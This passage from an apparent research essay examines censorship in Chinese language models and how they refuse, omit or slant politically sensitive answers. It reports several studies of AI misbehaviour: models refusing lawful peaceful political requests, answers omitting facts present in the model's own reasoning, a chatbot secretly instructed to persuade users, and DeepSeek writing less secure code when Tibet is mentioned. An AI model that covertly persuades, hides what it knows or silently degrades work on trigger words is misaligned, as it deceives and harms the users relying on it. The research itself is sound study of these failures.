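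Frank interfered with this internal signal in four models. Three of them, including Phi-4-mini, afterwards gave mostly accurate or partly accurate answers. Accuracy improved only slightly, however, as human coders judged 17 of 32 answers accurate with the interference and 15 of 32 without it. The fourth, Qwen3-8B, stopped refusing but got almost everything wrong. In 39 per cent of its answers it described a different event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. Frank concludes that this model's factual knowledge is entangled with its restrictions.

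The facts may still be in the model, though. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared Qwen3-8B with a Llama model and found a pattern of activity in Qwen that they call "CCP alignment", after the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening this pattern made the model answer a question about Tiananmen with propaganda, and weakening it made the answer more truthful. So Frank's cruder intervention may have garbled knowledge that the model still held.

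Jiralerspong and Bricken found a similar pattern in a DeepSeek model, but DeepSeek had built that model on a Qwen model, so the finding hardly counts as independent confirmation. They also found a pattern for "American exceptionalism" in Llama, though less consistently. They don't know whether either pattern came from deliberate training or from the text in the models' training data.

All these experiments used fairly small models and mostly asked about famous subjects. Chinese models can hold the facts about Tiananmen because journalists, exiles and historians have written a lot about it outside the censors' reach. Few people abroad write about a village where people are underpaid. If censors delete the posts about it, or the villagers never write any, a model from any country will probably contain nothing about it. Finding forbidden history in models is therefore weak evidence that they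 also hold the local grievances that a government might most want to hear about.

### What a state could get back

A government can restore withheld knowledge to chosen users while keeping it from everyone else, though this doesn't mean China does so for its officials. How much work this takes depends on where the knowledge was lost.

| Where the loss occurs | What the model still holds | What it would take to restore the knowledge |
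|---|---|---|
| Filter in the service | Everything it learned | Switching the filter off for some users |
| Post-training | Often the facts, though it seldom states them | A version with different post-training |
| Developer's word filter | Whatever other text supplied | The discarded text, if someone kept it, and more pretraining |
| Censors' deletions | Whatever survived elsewhere | Copies of the deleted text, and more pretraining |
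| People's own silence | Nothing | New information from the people themselves |

A government could avoid some of the pretraining by giving the model documents to consult. But the documents would have to contain the missing facts, and if they came from local officials like those in J. Prefecture, the most damaging complaints might already have been left out.

Different post-training would still require people who know what a candid answer would be and are allowed to write it. They could check foreign sources about Tiananmen, but there may be none to check about a land dispute from last year. The staff who rate the model's answers may also have learned about the country from censored text.

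A foreign model would solve only part of the problem. It might discuss forbidden history freely, but it would have learned about Chinese counties from much the same web, with the same posts missing and the same scripted articles. With an unrestricted model, foreign or domestic, the county official could read about 1989 but still could not find out how many families in the village think the county underpaid them.

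## What models under these rules refuse, avoid and misstate

A Chinese chatbot asked about a subject the government suppresses may refuse to answer, leave out the main facts or give a false answer. Pan and Xu measured how often each happens. In June 2023 they wrote 145 questions, all of the form "Please tell me about" some person, event or law. They took the subjects from posts that Chinese censors had deleted, from Human Rights Watch reports, and from Chinese Wikipedia pages that China had blocked one by one before it blocked the whole site. They asked each model the questions in Chinese, in up to 100 separate conversations.

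| Model | Developer's country | Refused | Wholly inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (2023) | China | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek (2025) | China | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot (2023) | China | 32% | 18% |
| ChatGLM (2023) | China | 10% | 9% |
| Llama 2, two versions (2023) | United States | 1% and 3% | Not measured |
| GPT-4 (2023) | United States | 2% | 10% |
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | United States | 0% | 6% |
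| GPT-4o (2025) | United States | 0% | 8% |

All nine models are now old. The four Chinese models differed a great deal from one another, and two of them were about as accurate as the American ones. BaiChuan made few errors partly because it answered so few questions. If the error rates are shares of all replies, including refusals, then about a fifth of the answers BaiChuan gave and about a third of DeepSeek's were wholly inaccurate.

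Pan and Xu count an answer as wholly inaccurate if it misses the key parts of the correct one. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, has to mention that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. The errors took three forms. In some answers, the model disputed the question. One replied that no official information in China showed Wei Jingsheng to be a democracy activist. In others, the model avoided the point. One that was asked about internet censorship said that the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law" and didn't mention the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign sites. In the rest, the model invented facts. One described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

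A made-up answer like that may not be deliberate. A model trained on little text about Liu may just guess, though the text may be scarce because censors removed it.

The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, but this is weak evidence of censorship. Excluding refusals, GPT-4's answers were about as short as DeepSeek's, and GPT-4o gave long answers on every topic.

Refusals varied by subject. BaiChuan most often refused questions about democratic movements, followed by ethnic minorities and then protests and associations, and the other Chinese models were similar. The Chinese models seldom refused questions about Chinese leaders and policies. Thirty of the 145 questions concerned subjects that people in China can discuss within limits, such as Xi Jinping, the law against domestic violence and George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller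 on these questions.

Refusals may have become more common after the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023. The version of ChatGLM in the study, released before then, refused 10 per cent of the questions, while the three Chinese models released later refused between 32 and 60 per cent. But ChatGLM is a single model, and its origin in academic research might equally explain its low refusal rate.

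These figures may understate what ordinary users encounter, because Pan and Xu sent their questions through the interface for software developers. When they tried the services by hand, Ernie Bot sometimes ended a conversation, suggested a new topic and erased the old exchange from the user's history.

Most of the questions are about famous dissidents, banned organisations and well-known events. Only about ten concern local disputes, and one of those appears to be the land protest in Panxu. All 145 questions ask for information, whereas the villager with the unpaid compensation also wanted help. Liu and colleagues tested requests like that on newer models in 2026.

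### The same request in China and abroad

Liu and colleagues wrote 12 requests about each of 18 policies, such as a pension reform and a rule on registering the press, for a total of 216. The 12 requests covered every combination of setting (China, a foreign democracy or an invented place), the writer's position (for or against the policy) and the writer's aim (to organise other people, for instance in a petition, strike or sit-in, or to write an essay or opinion piece alone). Every request was lawful and peaceful.

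The method is strong because the paired prompts are nearly identical. One is a request for help recruiting residents of Xi'an and Suzhou for a protest against the Chinese government's press rules. The other substitutes Tokyo, Osaka and the Japanese government but is otherwise identical. If a model refuses the first and helps with the second, neither general caution nor the topic can explain the difference.

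The four Chinese models were ByteDance's Doubao and recent versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. The four American models were GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The table gives the share of English-language requests they refused.

| Requests | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Set in China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Set in a foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Set in an invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |
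| To organise other people | 59.7% | 15.0% |
| To write something alone | 32.6% | 0.5% |

The Chinese models were 62 percentage points more likely to refuse a request when it named China than when it named a foreign democracy. They treated invented places much like foreign ones, so naming a place doesn't by itself explain the difference.

Collective-action potential raised refusals by another 27 points, whichever side the writer was on. Refusals rose from 24 per cent for writing alone to 54 per cent for organising among supporters of a policy, and from 42 to 66 per cent among opponents. The models were therefore more likely to refuse a citizen who wanted to recruit neighbours for a sit-in in favour of the government than one who wanted to write an article against it. King and colleagues had found that human censors in the early 2010s also gave priority to stopping collective action, but criticism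 itself made no measurable difference to those censors, whereas opposing a policy raised the models' refusals by 15 points.

Some of the 27 points may reflect a reluctance to organise anything. Liu and colleagues included a few harmless requests, such as one about a library's charity book drive, and refusals of these rose by 8 points when they involved organising. The study covered only four Chinese models, so it is uncertain how much of the remaining difference would hold for others. That difference is statistically significant on one test but not on a stricter one.

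The average also hides large differences between companies:

| Model | Refused, set in China | Refused, set in a foreign democracy | Added by organising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 99% | 61% | 49 points |
| DeepSeek | 90% | 11% | −2 points |
| Kimi | 85% | 11% | 19 points |
| Qwen | 71% | 13% | 42 points |

DeepSeek treated requests about China very differently from requests about other countries, but it did not distinguish between organising a crowd and writing an essay. Chinese local governments rushed to install DeepSeek in early 2025. Their versions may be older or modified, but if they behave like this one, many offices have chosen the least selective of the four models.

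When the experiment was run in Chinese, organising still raised refusals by about 29 points, but the gap between China and foreign democracies shrank from 62 points to about 18. This was partly because the models withheld help differently. In Chinese, 23 per cent of answers to political requests were heavily qualified or steered the user elsewhere while giving at most part of the help, compared with 2 per cent in English. Counting these answers as unhelpful widens the Chinese-language gap to 32 points. An auditor who worked only in English or counted only open refusals would miss most of this deflection. The Chinese figures are preliminary because only AI reviewers had coded the answers. In English, human coders checked a sample of 480 answers and agreed closely with the AI reviewers.

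### Criticism that organises nobody

The 42 per cent refusal rate for opponents writing alone is an average over all three settings, and the rate for China must be much higher. Half of the requests set in China were about organising. Even if the Chinese models refused every one of those, they must have refused at least 72 per cent of the other half to reach 86 per cent overall. The same arithmetic gives at least 80 per cent for DeepSeek. These figures include requests from people who wanted to praise a policy, whom the models generally refused less often, so the rate for critics of the Chinese government is probably higher still.

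By comparison, the censors whom King and colleagues studied deleted about 10 per cent of posts on policy topics.

Liu and colleagues gave the four Chinese models the same requests in Chinese, and asked only whether each one involved mobilising people. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly classified 95 per cent of the requests to write alone and all but one of those to organise. So these three refuse criticism even though they can tell it apart from organising, which is the distinction the censors made. Doubao often refused even to classify the requests. It did so 61 of the 72 times it was asked about organising in China on a political matter, but never when the activity was apolitical. The subject alone was apparently enough to trigger a refusal, even though classifying a request doesn't help anyone organise.

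From these results, Liu and colleagues argue that the rules have extended control to more speech and left the ruler with less information. Criticism was useful to the state because of the information it contained, but a company gains nothing from that information, so its model refuses requests involving criticism as well as those involving organising.

The refusal rates support the first half of this argument. The second half is weaker because of what the requests were about and what a refusal does.

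Twelve of the 18 policies concern elections or civil liberties, including how leaders are chosen, how long their terms last and what people may write online. Censors in the early 2010s already deleted criticism of censorship, and the ruler in Lorentzen's model tolerates news only of local failings. Every request set in China named a policy of "the Chinese government". None accused a village secretary of keeping the compensation money, the kind of report that could help a ruler most. A model that refuses to write an essay on term lengths might still help write that complaint.

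The essays would also have contained little that officials didn't know. The requests were for the model to collect official statistics, weigh the sources and answer opposing arguments. A ruler could have learned from the essays only that one more person opposed the policy, which is somewhat useful, but much less useful than a name and a sum of money.

A refusal also differs from a deletion because someone whom a chatbot refuses can still write the post without help. How much criticism is lost depends on the refusal rate, how many people ask a chatbot, and how many give up when refused. Suppose that 1,000 people want to criticise a policy and 300 ask a chatbot, which refuses 72 per cent, or 216. If half of those give up, 108 pieces of criticism are never written, roughly the tenth that censors used to delete. If 900 people ask and everyone refused gives up, 648 are lost. Liu and colleagues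 measured only the refusal rate. The other two numbers depend on users' habits, which could change quickly as people do more of their writing with models.

It is also unclear why the models refuse so broadly. Liu and colleagues suggest three possible causes: companies' caution about vague rules, safety training on other harmful requests that also makes models refuse political ones, and the state media in the training text. Their experiment can't distinguish between these causes. If caution is the cause, clearer guidance could bring back some of the criticism.

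### American models that protect foreign rulers

One comparison offers only thin evidence that Chinese models are distinctive. Liu and colleagues also gave the models 58 requests to help with authoritarian rule, such as manipulating an election or suppressing an opposition, and matched them with 58 equally harmful non-political requests. The Chinese models refused 89 per cent of the political requests and the American models 65 per cent. For the non-political requests, the figures were 100 and 94 per cent. The gap between the two groups was about 18 points larger for the political requests.

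Chance could easily have produced this difference. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four, 17 give a difference at least as large. Much of it comes from Gemini, which refused only 21 per cent of the political requests. The difference disappears without Gemini and GPT-4o, because GPT-5.5 and Claude refused about as many requests as the Chinese models did. Most people would want a model to refuse such requests, so a high refusal rate is weak evidence of censorship.

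American models also treat China as a special case. In the main experiment they refused 23 per cent of requests about China, and almost all the refused requests were to organise people. The published totals imply that they refused about 45 per cent of the requests to organise people there and at most 1 or 2 per cent of the requests to write alone. By refusing mainly requests to organise, the American models resembled the censors of the early 2010s more than the Chinese models did.

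The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) describes similar behaviour towards other governments. The Board, a group of independent experts that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models, most of them American, for protest flyers and poems that criticised political leaders. On average the models refused 34 per cent of the requests about countries that restrict political speech (China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand, Turkey and Cambodia) and 14 per cent of those about countries that don't.

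Refusals also differ widely between models, which the averages don't show. Osmonbekov reports that Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping and all five against the Saudi crown prince, but wrote all five against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused no requests about any country. Companies under the same laws evidently made very different choices, or got different results without choosing them.

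Some models explained their behaviour, but their explanations are poor evidence of its cause. The Oversight Board notes that models sometimes cited a general policy against criticising named leaders and then criticised Trump. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the king, although the request came from Australia. Models that advised against protesting in restrictive countries often mentioned the danger to the user. That concern is reasonable for a demonstration in Beijing, and may explain why American models hesitate to help with one. It explains the Chinese models' behaviour less convincingly, because writing an article against the government can also be dangerous in China, and the American models almost always agreed to write one.

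Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, also found that models of several origins refused most often when a question concerned China or Russia and least often when it concerned the United States or France. Llama 3.1 8B, a small American model, had the highest refusal rate at 63 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for Qwen, 37 for GPT-4o and 26 for a DeepSeek model. But a language model wrote each country's version of the questions, and nothing ensured that the versions were equally provocative, a problem that the twin requests of Liu and colleagues don't have.

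In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) gave models 3,121 Wikipedia pages and asked them to repeat each one. A model needs no knowledge of Tiananmen to copy a paragraph about it, so gaps in the training text can't explain a refusal. DeepSeek refused 2.5 per cent of all the pages in English, and GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 per cent. On pages about subjects sensitive in China, DeepSeek refused 31 per cent, GPT-4.1 about 5 per cent and GPT-5 less than 1 per cent.

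DeepSeek was also far more consistent than GPT-4.1. Dai and colleagues repeated the test every two weeks in the summer of 2025. Between rounds, GPT-4.1 changed its response to 5.6 per cent of the pages, while DeepSeek changed its response to 0.2 per cent or less. Many of DeepSeek's refusals were error messages with the words "Content Exists Risk", which suggests a filter applying a fixed rule.

OpenAI's filter flagged about 5 per cent of pages about these Chinese subjects, a higher share than in any other category, usually for violence. A page about persecution is likely to describe violence, so a filter built to protect users from gore can hide what a government did. Training text may also contribute, since Ahmed and colleagues found signs of censored Chinese text in every model they tested.

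Lijffijt and De Bie (2025) asked 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models, in the six official languages of the United Nations, about political figures. They found both refusals and omissions in models from all three groups, mostly on matters sensitive to the developer's domestic audience.

So models under no such legal duty also refuse some of what Chinese models refuse about China. The American models in the experiment by Liu and colleagues give a rough idea of how much. The gap in refusals between the Chinese and American models is at most 56 points for requests to organise people in China, and at least 70 for requests to write something alone. The Chinese models therefore differ most from the American ones on the kind of speech that is least threatening to a ruler. General caution about China is not enough to explain this, though Chinese law may not be the whole reason either, because the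 two groups of developers differ in other ways.

### Official answers to questions about other countries

As models refuse fewer questions, auditors have begun to measure what their answers contain. The US government's CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and listed censorship as one of their risks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers to politically sensitive questions as the American models in the comparison.

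Two months later CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking. Its answers in Chinese agreed with party talking points about as often as those of the most censored DeepSeek model CAISI had tested, but its answers in Spanish and Arabic hardly ever did. CAISI had added questions since its first report, so comparing the scores in the two reports can't show whether Chinese models were becoming more or less censored. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which has an interest in the success of American models, but researchers with no such interest have found similar results.

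CEIAS, a research institute in Slovakia, tested whether the official line also appears in answers about other countries. In April 2026 it asked four Chinese models 40 questions about each of 37 places, on subjects from cuisine to political opposition. When asked how Australia views the current international order, Kimi K2.5 began with Australia, moved on to China's peaceful development under the Communist Party, and did not return to Australian views. Answers about food, geography and history were usually fine, except those about Taiwan.

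On the ten most sensitive topics, content about China displaced much or all of the answer in 24 per cent of cases in English and 59 per cent in Mandarin:

| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

The topic of a question triggered the official language, whether or not the country involved was friendly to China. A question about the opposition in Kenya could therefore be handled as if it were about the opposition in China. It is hard to see why the state would need this, since a Chinese trade official who wants to know what Australians think gains nothing from reading Beijing's own position.

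The experiment has limits. Another language model, Claude, scored the answers, and CEIAS asked each question only once per language. It reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosting companies, some of which may add their own instructions. All four models come from companies under the same rules, but Qwen's answers hardly depended on the language, so the rules leave developers some choice.

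These results seem to conflict with Pan and Xu's finding that the language of the question mattered less than where the developer was based. But Pan and Xu counted refusals in older models, whereas CAISI and CEIAS checked answers for official positions. Models may now refuse about as often in either language but still follow the party line more closely in Chinese. Liu and colleagues complicate this a little, since they found fewer open refusals about China in Chinese than one would expect from the English results, and more deflection.

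Auditors in Estonia found official Chinese positions in answers about the war in Ukraine. *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally* reports that DeepSeek, when asked about the killings in Bucha, vaguely acknowledged international concern and then added that China "has consistently supported peace and dialogue", although the question was not about China.

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning can show what the answer leaves out. In a study described by CEIAS, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara compared DeepSeek's reasoning with its final answers and found that the answers omitted or reworded sensitive facts that appeared in the reasoning. The China Media Project, a research group, studied the instructions that Qwen3 wrote for itself. Those for questions about China included "Keep the answer positive and constructive", while those for questions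 about the United States, Kenya or Belgium were to be neutral and objective. Such reasoning doesn't reliably show how a model works, but if a fact appears in it, the model had that fact available.

### Recipes, travel and computer code

Restrictions meant for political topics also interfere with non-political requests. Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about Mutianyu, a popular section of the Great Wall, and it refused. They suspect a nearby inscription praising Mao Zedong caused the refusal. When CEIAS asked Qwen about the national cuisine of Taiwan, the answer began by stating that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China. Of 160 answers about Taiwan from the four models, 81 per cent showed significant censorship, including some about food and geography.

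A tourist can look up the Great Wall elsewhere, but errors in computer code are more serious because the user may not notice them. CEIAS reports that researchers at the security company CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 to write programs and found that about 19 per cent of the code was insecure. When they added a politically sensitive detail to the same task, such as that the program was for use in Tibet, severe security flaws became up to 50 per cent more likely. If that increase applies to the 19 per cent, the rate would rise to about 28 per cent.

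Post-training that teaches a model to respond badly to certain words could unintentionally make it respond badly to them everywhere, although the CrowdStrike result doesn't establish that this happened. The result also covers only one model, from early 2025, and the figure is for the worst cases, so other sensitive words may have a much smaller effect.

If newer models have the same fault, some of the harm would fall on the state itself. A foreign company can usually leave Tibet out of its request, but an engineer who maintains the water system for a county government there would have good reason to mention it, and might then install a less secure program without knowing that mentioning Tibet had weakened it.

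## What citizens learn from such models

A slanted answer misleads a citizen only if she asks about the subject, doesn't check the answer elsewhere and believes what she reads. If she repeats it, it also reaches people who never asked. Research on older forms of censorship covers most of these steps, and recent experiments with chatbots cover whether people believe the answers.

### Who asks, and about what

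More than 700 million people in China, over half the population, used generative AI by the end of June 2026, according to an official survey reported in Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026). A year earlier the figure was 515 million, and China Daily (2025) reported that more than 90 per cent of users turned to Chinese models first. Of the 2026 users, 76 per cent ask questions, 48 per cent work on images or video, and 38 per cent work on text, according to Yicai Global's *China’s AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026).

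ByteDance's Doubao is the most popular app. 凤凰网's *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜* (2026) gives it 382 million monthly users in the first half of 2026, compared with 167 million for Qwen and 130 million for DeepSeek. When Liu, Yu and colleagues tested Doubao in English, it refused 99 per cent of political requests set in China.

People mostly use these apps in short bursts. According to 金融界's *豆包、DeepSeek分居月人均使用频次和时长首位，QuestMobile报告称AI入口大战接近尾声* (2026), the average Doubao user opened the app 72 times in September 2026 and spent a total of 132.5 minutes on it, or under two minutes a visit. That is enough time to ask a quick question, but not to question the answer much.

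None of these figures measures how often people ask about politics. An American experiment suggests that any one political subject comes up rarely. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot with the usual features and paid 3,160 registered voters to use it. They secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. After five weeks, the subject had come up in conversations with only a third of these users. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end of the eight weeks, 40 per cent still had not had a conversation that mentioned basic income.

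Chinese users might raise political subjects even less often, out of caution, or more often, because they have fewer other places to ask. But few people have a pressing reason to ask about basic income, while a villager whose compensation hasn't arrived has a strong reason to ask about land. So most users probably seldom run into the restrictions, and those who run into them most probably include many with a grievance against the government.

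### Why few people look elsewhere

A citizen who doubts a chatbot's answer can look for another source, and software that gets around the Great Firewall is neither rare nor very expensive. Margaret Roberts, the political scientist who studied deletions on social media with King and Pan, offers an explanation for why most people don't bother. She describes three methods of censorship. *Fear* is the threat of punishment, *friction* makes information slower, more expensive or more awkward to reach, and *flooding* publishes so much other material that people are distracted from it. As she told Farrell in *China is weaponizing online distraction*, friction and flooding steer people away without making it obvious that censorship has affected them. Stanford REAP's *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts* compares friction to a tax, and even a small tax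 is enough to put off someone who is only mildly curious.

In *Resilience to Online Censorship* (2020), Roberts argues that to resist censorship, people must know about it, have an incentive to seek what is missing, and have the means to get it. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested what happens when people receive only the means. They recruited about 1,800 students at two Beijing universities, set aside those who already had tools for getting past the firewall, and gave a random two-thirds of the rest a free 18-month subscription to a fast tool.

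Only 55 per cent of the students offered the subscription activated it. Some students had also won a free video service account at the same time, and 86 per cent of them activated that account within a week. Among students who received only the subscription and used it actively, fewer than 5 per cent regularly read foreign news sites.

Fewer than 1 per cent of the students were unaware of censorship, so ignorance of it can't explain the low demand. Fear wasn't the main obstacle either. Some of the students with subscriptions also received newsletters describing blocked news sites, which had little effect. They were then given four quizzes whose answers were on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*, with $2.50 for a correct answer. That was enough to get them reading, and many continued after the payments stopped. By the end, 23 per cent of this group paid to keep the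 subscription. Chen and Yang conclude that an important reason for the low demand was that students underestimated what foreign news would add to what they already read, though they can't rule out other explanations, such as habit.

The reading changed the students' views a good deal. Compared with students who had no access, those who had received both the subscription and the encouragement

- answered 0.9 more questions correctly out of seven about recent censored events
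- rated their trust in the central government 1.58 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10
- expected China's economy to grow by 5.9 per cent in 2017 instead of 6.8
- were 13.5 percentage points more likely to plan on graduate study abroad.

They were no more likely to report taking part in protests. Their beliefs also did not become more accurate in every respect. They were too pessimistic about the Chinese stock market, and their forecasts for American growth became less accurate.

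The experiment ended in 2017 and covered students at selective universities, so the numbers may not apply to a farmer in 2026. But it is probably true more generally that people don't search for something they don't expect to be worth finding. A chatbot answer that looks complete gives them even less reason to search.

Censorship that interrupts a habit can instead increase people's access to information. In *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, Hobbs and Roberts (2018) studied Instagram users in China after the government suddenly blocked the app in September 2014. About 53 per cent of previously active users got around the block and kept using the app. The tools they used also gave them access to sites that had been blocked for years, including Twitter. On the day of the block, the number of people using Twitter from mainland China rose by about 30 per cent, and the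 number of new accounts by more than 600 per cent. About 80 per cent of the accounts that these newcomers first followed belonged to entertainers and athletes, but within two days the newcomers were discussing Hong Kong, where protests were under way, as often as established users were.

The students hardly used their free access for news. The Instagram users already knew what they were missing, so they went to some trouble to get access and ended up talking about protests. If the government switched off Doubao, many people might learn to get around the firewall within a week. But a chatbot that still helps with homework and recipes doesn't interrupt anyone's habits when it says little about land compensation. The limit on refusals in China's technical standards may therefore help the censors as well as the users, because people are less likely to notice that something is off limits.

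Some users switch between models depending on what they want to discuss. A graduate student interviewed for *Which AI do you trust?* in Melbourne Asia Review said she uses DeepSeek because she would rather keep her information in China. When she wants to complain about her university, she uses ChatGPT so that the Chinese government won't find out. She gets an answer from outside the censored system, and Chinese officials miss a complaint they might have learned from.

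### Whether they believe the answer

Chatbots that argue openly can change people's minds. In an American experiment described in AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in earlier elections. Versions of the experiment in Canada and Poland produced larger effects.

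The secret campaign about basic income had far less effect. After eight weeks it had shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread), while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted opinion in another group by 0.36. Velez and colleagues estimate that these effects equal changes of 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a payment of $1,500 a month, and the 1-point change is indistinguishable from zero.

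A chatbot that expresses official values when somebody asks about politics doesn't quite match either case. It needn't wait for an opening as the secret campaigner does, because the user has raised the subject, but it doesn't usually try to win an argument either. The closest match is a smaller test that Velez and colleagues ran before the main one. They paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was told either to present social media favourably or to weigh its good and bad sides. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations more than the balanced one, and a difference of 0.101 remained three weeks later. The effect is modest, but it came from one assigned conversation.

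Knowing where a model comes from may not make people discount its answers. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, had 403 American adults debate a chatbot that they introduced as either American or Chinese. Both groups talked to GPT-4o, which was instructed to argue against the participant's opinion. People who were told that it was Chinese began with less trust in its intentions but changed their minds just as much. A warning about persuasion seems to work better than a label of origin. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a general warning gave participants some protection when they read it before talking to a model that tried to change their views. Users can learn from the filing number displayed in many Chinese apps that officials have accepted the model, but not how its answers lean.

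In China, a label of origin may even add to a model's credibility. *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (2026) compared trust in DeepSeek and ChatGPT among Chinese users. Those with low trust in institutions rated the two about equally reliable, averaging 3.36 and 3.38. Those with high trust gave DeepSeek 3.81 and ChatGPT 3.62. The gap in emotional trust was wider, at 3.68 against 3.25. So the people most inclined to accept an official account may also be the most inclined to accept it from a Chinese chatbot, although the survey measured trust, not changes in belief.

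The persuasion experiments took place in democracies, where people can easily hear the other side, and their chatbots didn't defend a government's record to its own citizens, so the results may not apply to China. The Beijing students provide some indirect evidence. They changed their views substantially after reading uncensored news, and those who had known least changed most. This suggests that withholding such information makes a real difference to what people believe, whether a firewall or a chatbot withholds it.

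### Why an omission can mislead more than a refusal

Someone who opens a blocked page gets an error message and knows she hasn't got the information she wanted. A chatbot can leave out the same facts and still give her an answer that looks complete. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025), a study of chatbot answers about political figures, calls open refusals and error messages *hard censorship*, and selective omission or downplaying *soft censorship*. The models it tested typically did only one of the two.

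The difference matters for what a reader can infer. Suppose the villager thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the county broke its own compensation rules. She asks a chatbot, and the answer doesn't mention any breach. A candid model would have reported a breach 80 per cent of the time if there had been one. If she takes the chatbot to be candid, she should now put the chance of a breach at

(0.4 × 0.2) / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 1) ≈ 0.12.

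If she knows it would have reported a breach only 10 per cent of the time, she learns almost nothing from the answer, and her estimate should fall only to about 0.38. She is in the same position as the ruler who treats a frightened county's silence like an open county's silence.

Suppose the chatbot refuses to discuss the subject, and that it does this half the time when there has been a breach and a fifth of the time when there hasn't. Her estimate should rise from 0.40 to about 0.63. The refusal gives her good reason to be more suspicious, even though it contains no facts about the county. Her estimate should rise only if refusals are more common when there has been a breach. If a filter reacts to the word "compensation" whatever the county has done, her estimate should stay at 0.40.

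To make the right allowance, she would have to know how often the chatbot leaves things out on this subject, which is hard to learn from its answers. An answer about internet regulation that omits the Great Firewall will look complete to a reader who has never heard of it. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), which deals with political bias in models generally, notes that users often can't detect a slant in any single response, because the slant consists of treating similar cases differently. They would have to ask about two governments and compare the replies.

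A neutral tone probably makes this worse. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), participants agreed with a model more often when it checked facts than when it gave opinions. Readers are more likely to dispute an answer that calls the county's policy wise than one that lists the official procedure and the date of the last payment, which looks like information. People may also see such answers without choosing to use a chatbot, since search engines now put generated summaries above their results. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports that these summaries can sway opinion too.

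### What people gain

Most of what people ask about has nothing to do with politics, and on those subjects a state-aligned model can be as useful as any other. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), 4,088 Americans discussed policy questions with several models, including DeepSeek-V3. The Chinese government has little reason to care what Americans conclude on these questions. The conversations shifted participants' views much as deliberative polls do, in which ordinary people discuss an issue in depth before giving an opinion. DeepSeek's effect did not differ significantly from that of the other models, and participants rated it more accurate and compelling than GPT-5.

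Non-political knowledge can also help people deal with the state. A chatbot that won't discuss whether the county cheated a villager may still explain the land law, and she can use the explanation to work out roughly what she should have received, which she might not have managed with a search engine and a page of legal prose. The benefits can extend to public life. *Sensitive Prompts and Cultural Contexts* cites an experiment in which Chinese government chatbots made citizens more willing to take part in public affairs online.

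Models may even reveal facts that other Chinese sources leave out. Baidu's encyclopedia has no page on the killings of 1989, for instance, but Qwen models occasionally answer questions about them correctly. For *Controlling information in the age of AI*, Reporters Without Borders asked three Chinese chatbots about China's place in its press freedom ranking. DeepSeek replied that it had not been trained to answer, and Ernie dismissed the organisation as a Western political instrument. Qwen gave China's ranking for 2024, but added that the government guarantees free expression.

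Accidental disclosures like this are unreliable. Readers can't tell a correct answer from an invented one unless they already know the facts, and developers can stop the model from repeating any disclosure they notice.

Whether such a model leaves citizens better or worse informed depends on what they would have used instead. A villager who would otherwise have asked nobody, or searched the censored web, probably gains on most subjects and may lose little on forbidden ones. Someone who used to compare several sources could lose more, particularly if she decides after reading the chatbot's answer that she can stop. A student who would have used an uncensored model is clearly worse informed on political subjects.

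### What citizens learn about one another

A resident can know that the county underpaid without knowing that the neighbours know it too. In Kuran's threshold model, whether people join a protest depends on what they expect others to do, so a chatbot can affect protest by changing those expectations, even if it changes nobody's opinion of the government.

Suppose all ten households in a village ask Doubao about their compensation on the same evening. Each may learn what the law says but won't learn that the other nine asked. If they had asked in a village group chat or on Weibo, each would have seen the others' messages and perhaps some angry replies. In the village where one household's complaint led to nine more, the second household would not have heard about the first complaint if it had been made to a chatbot.

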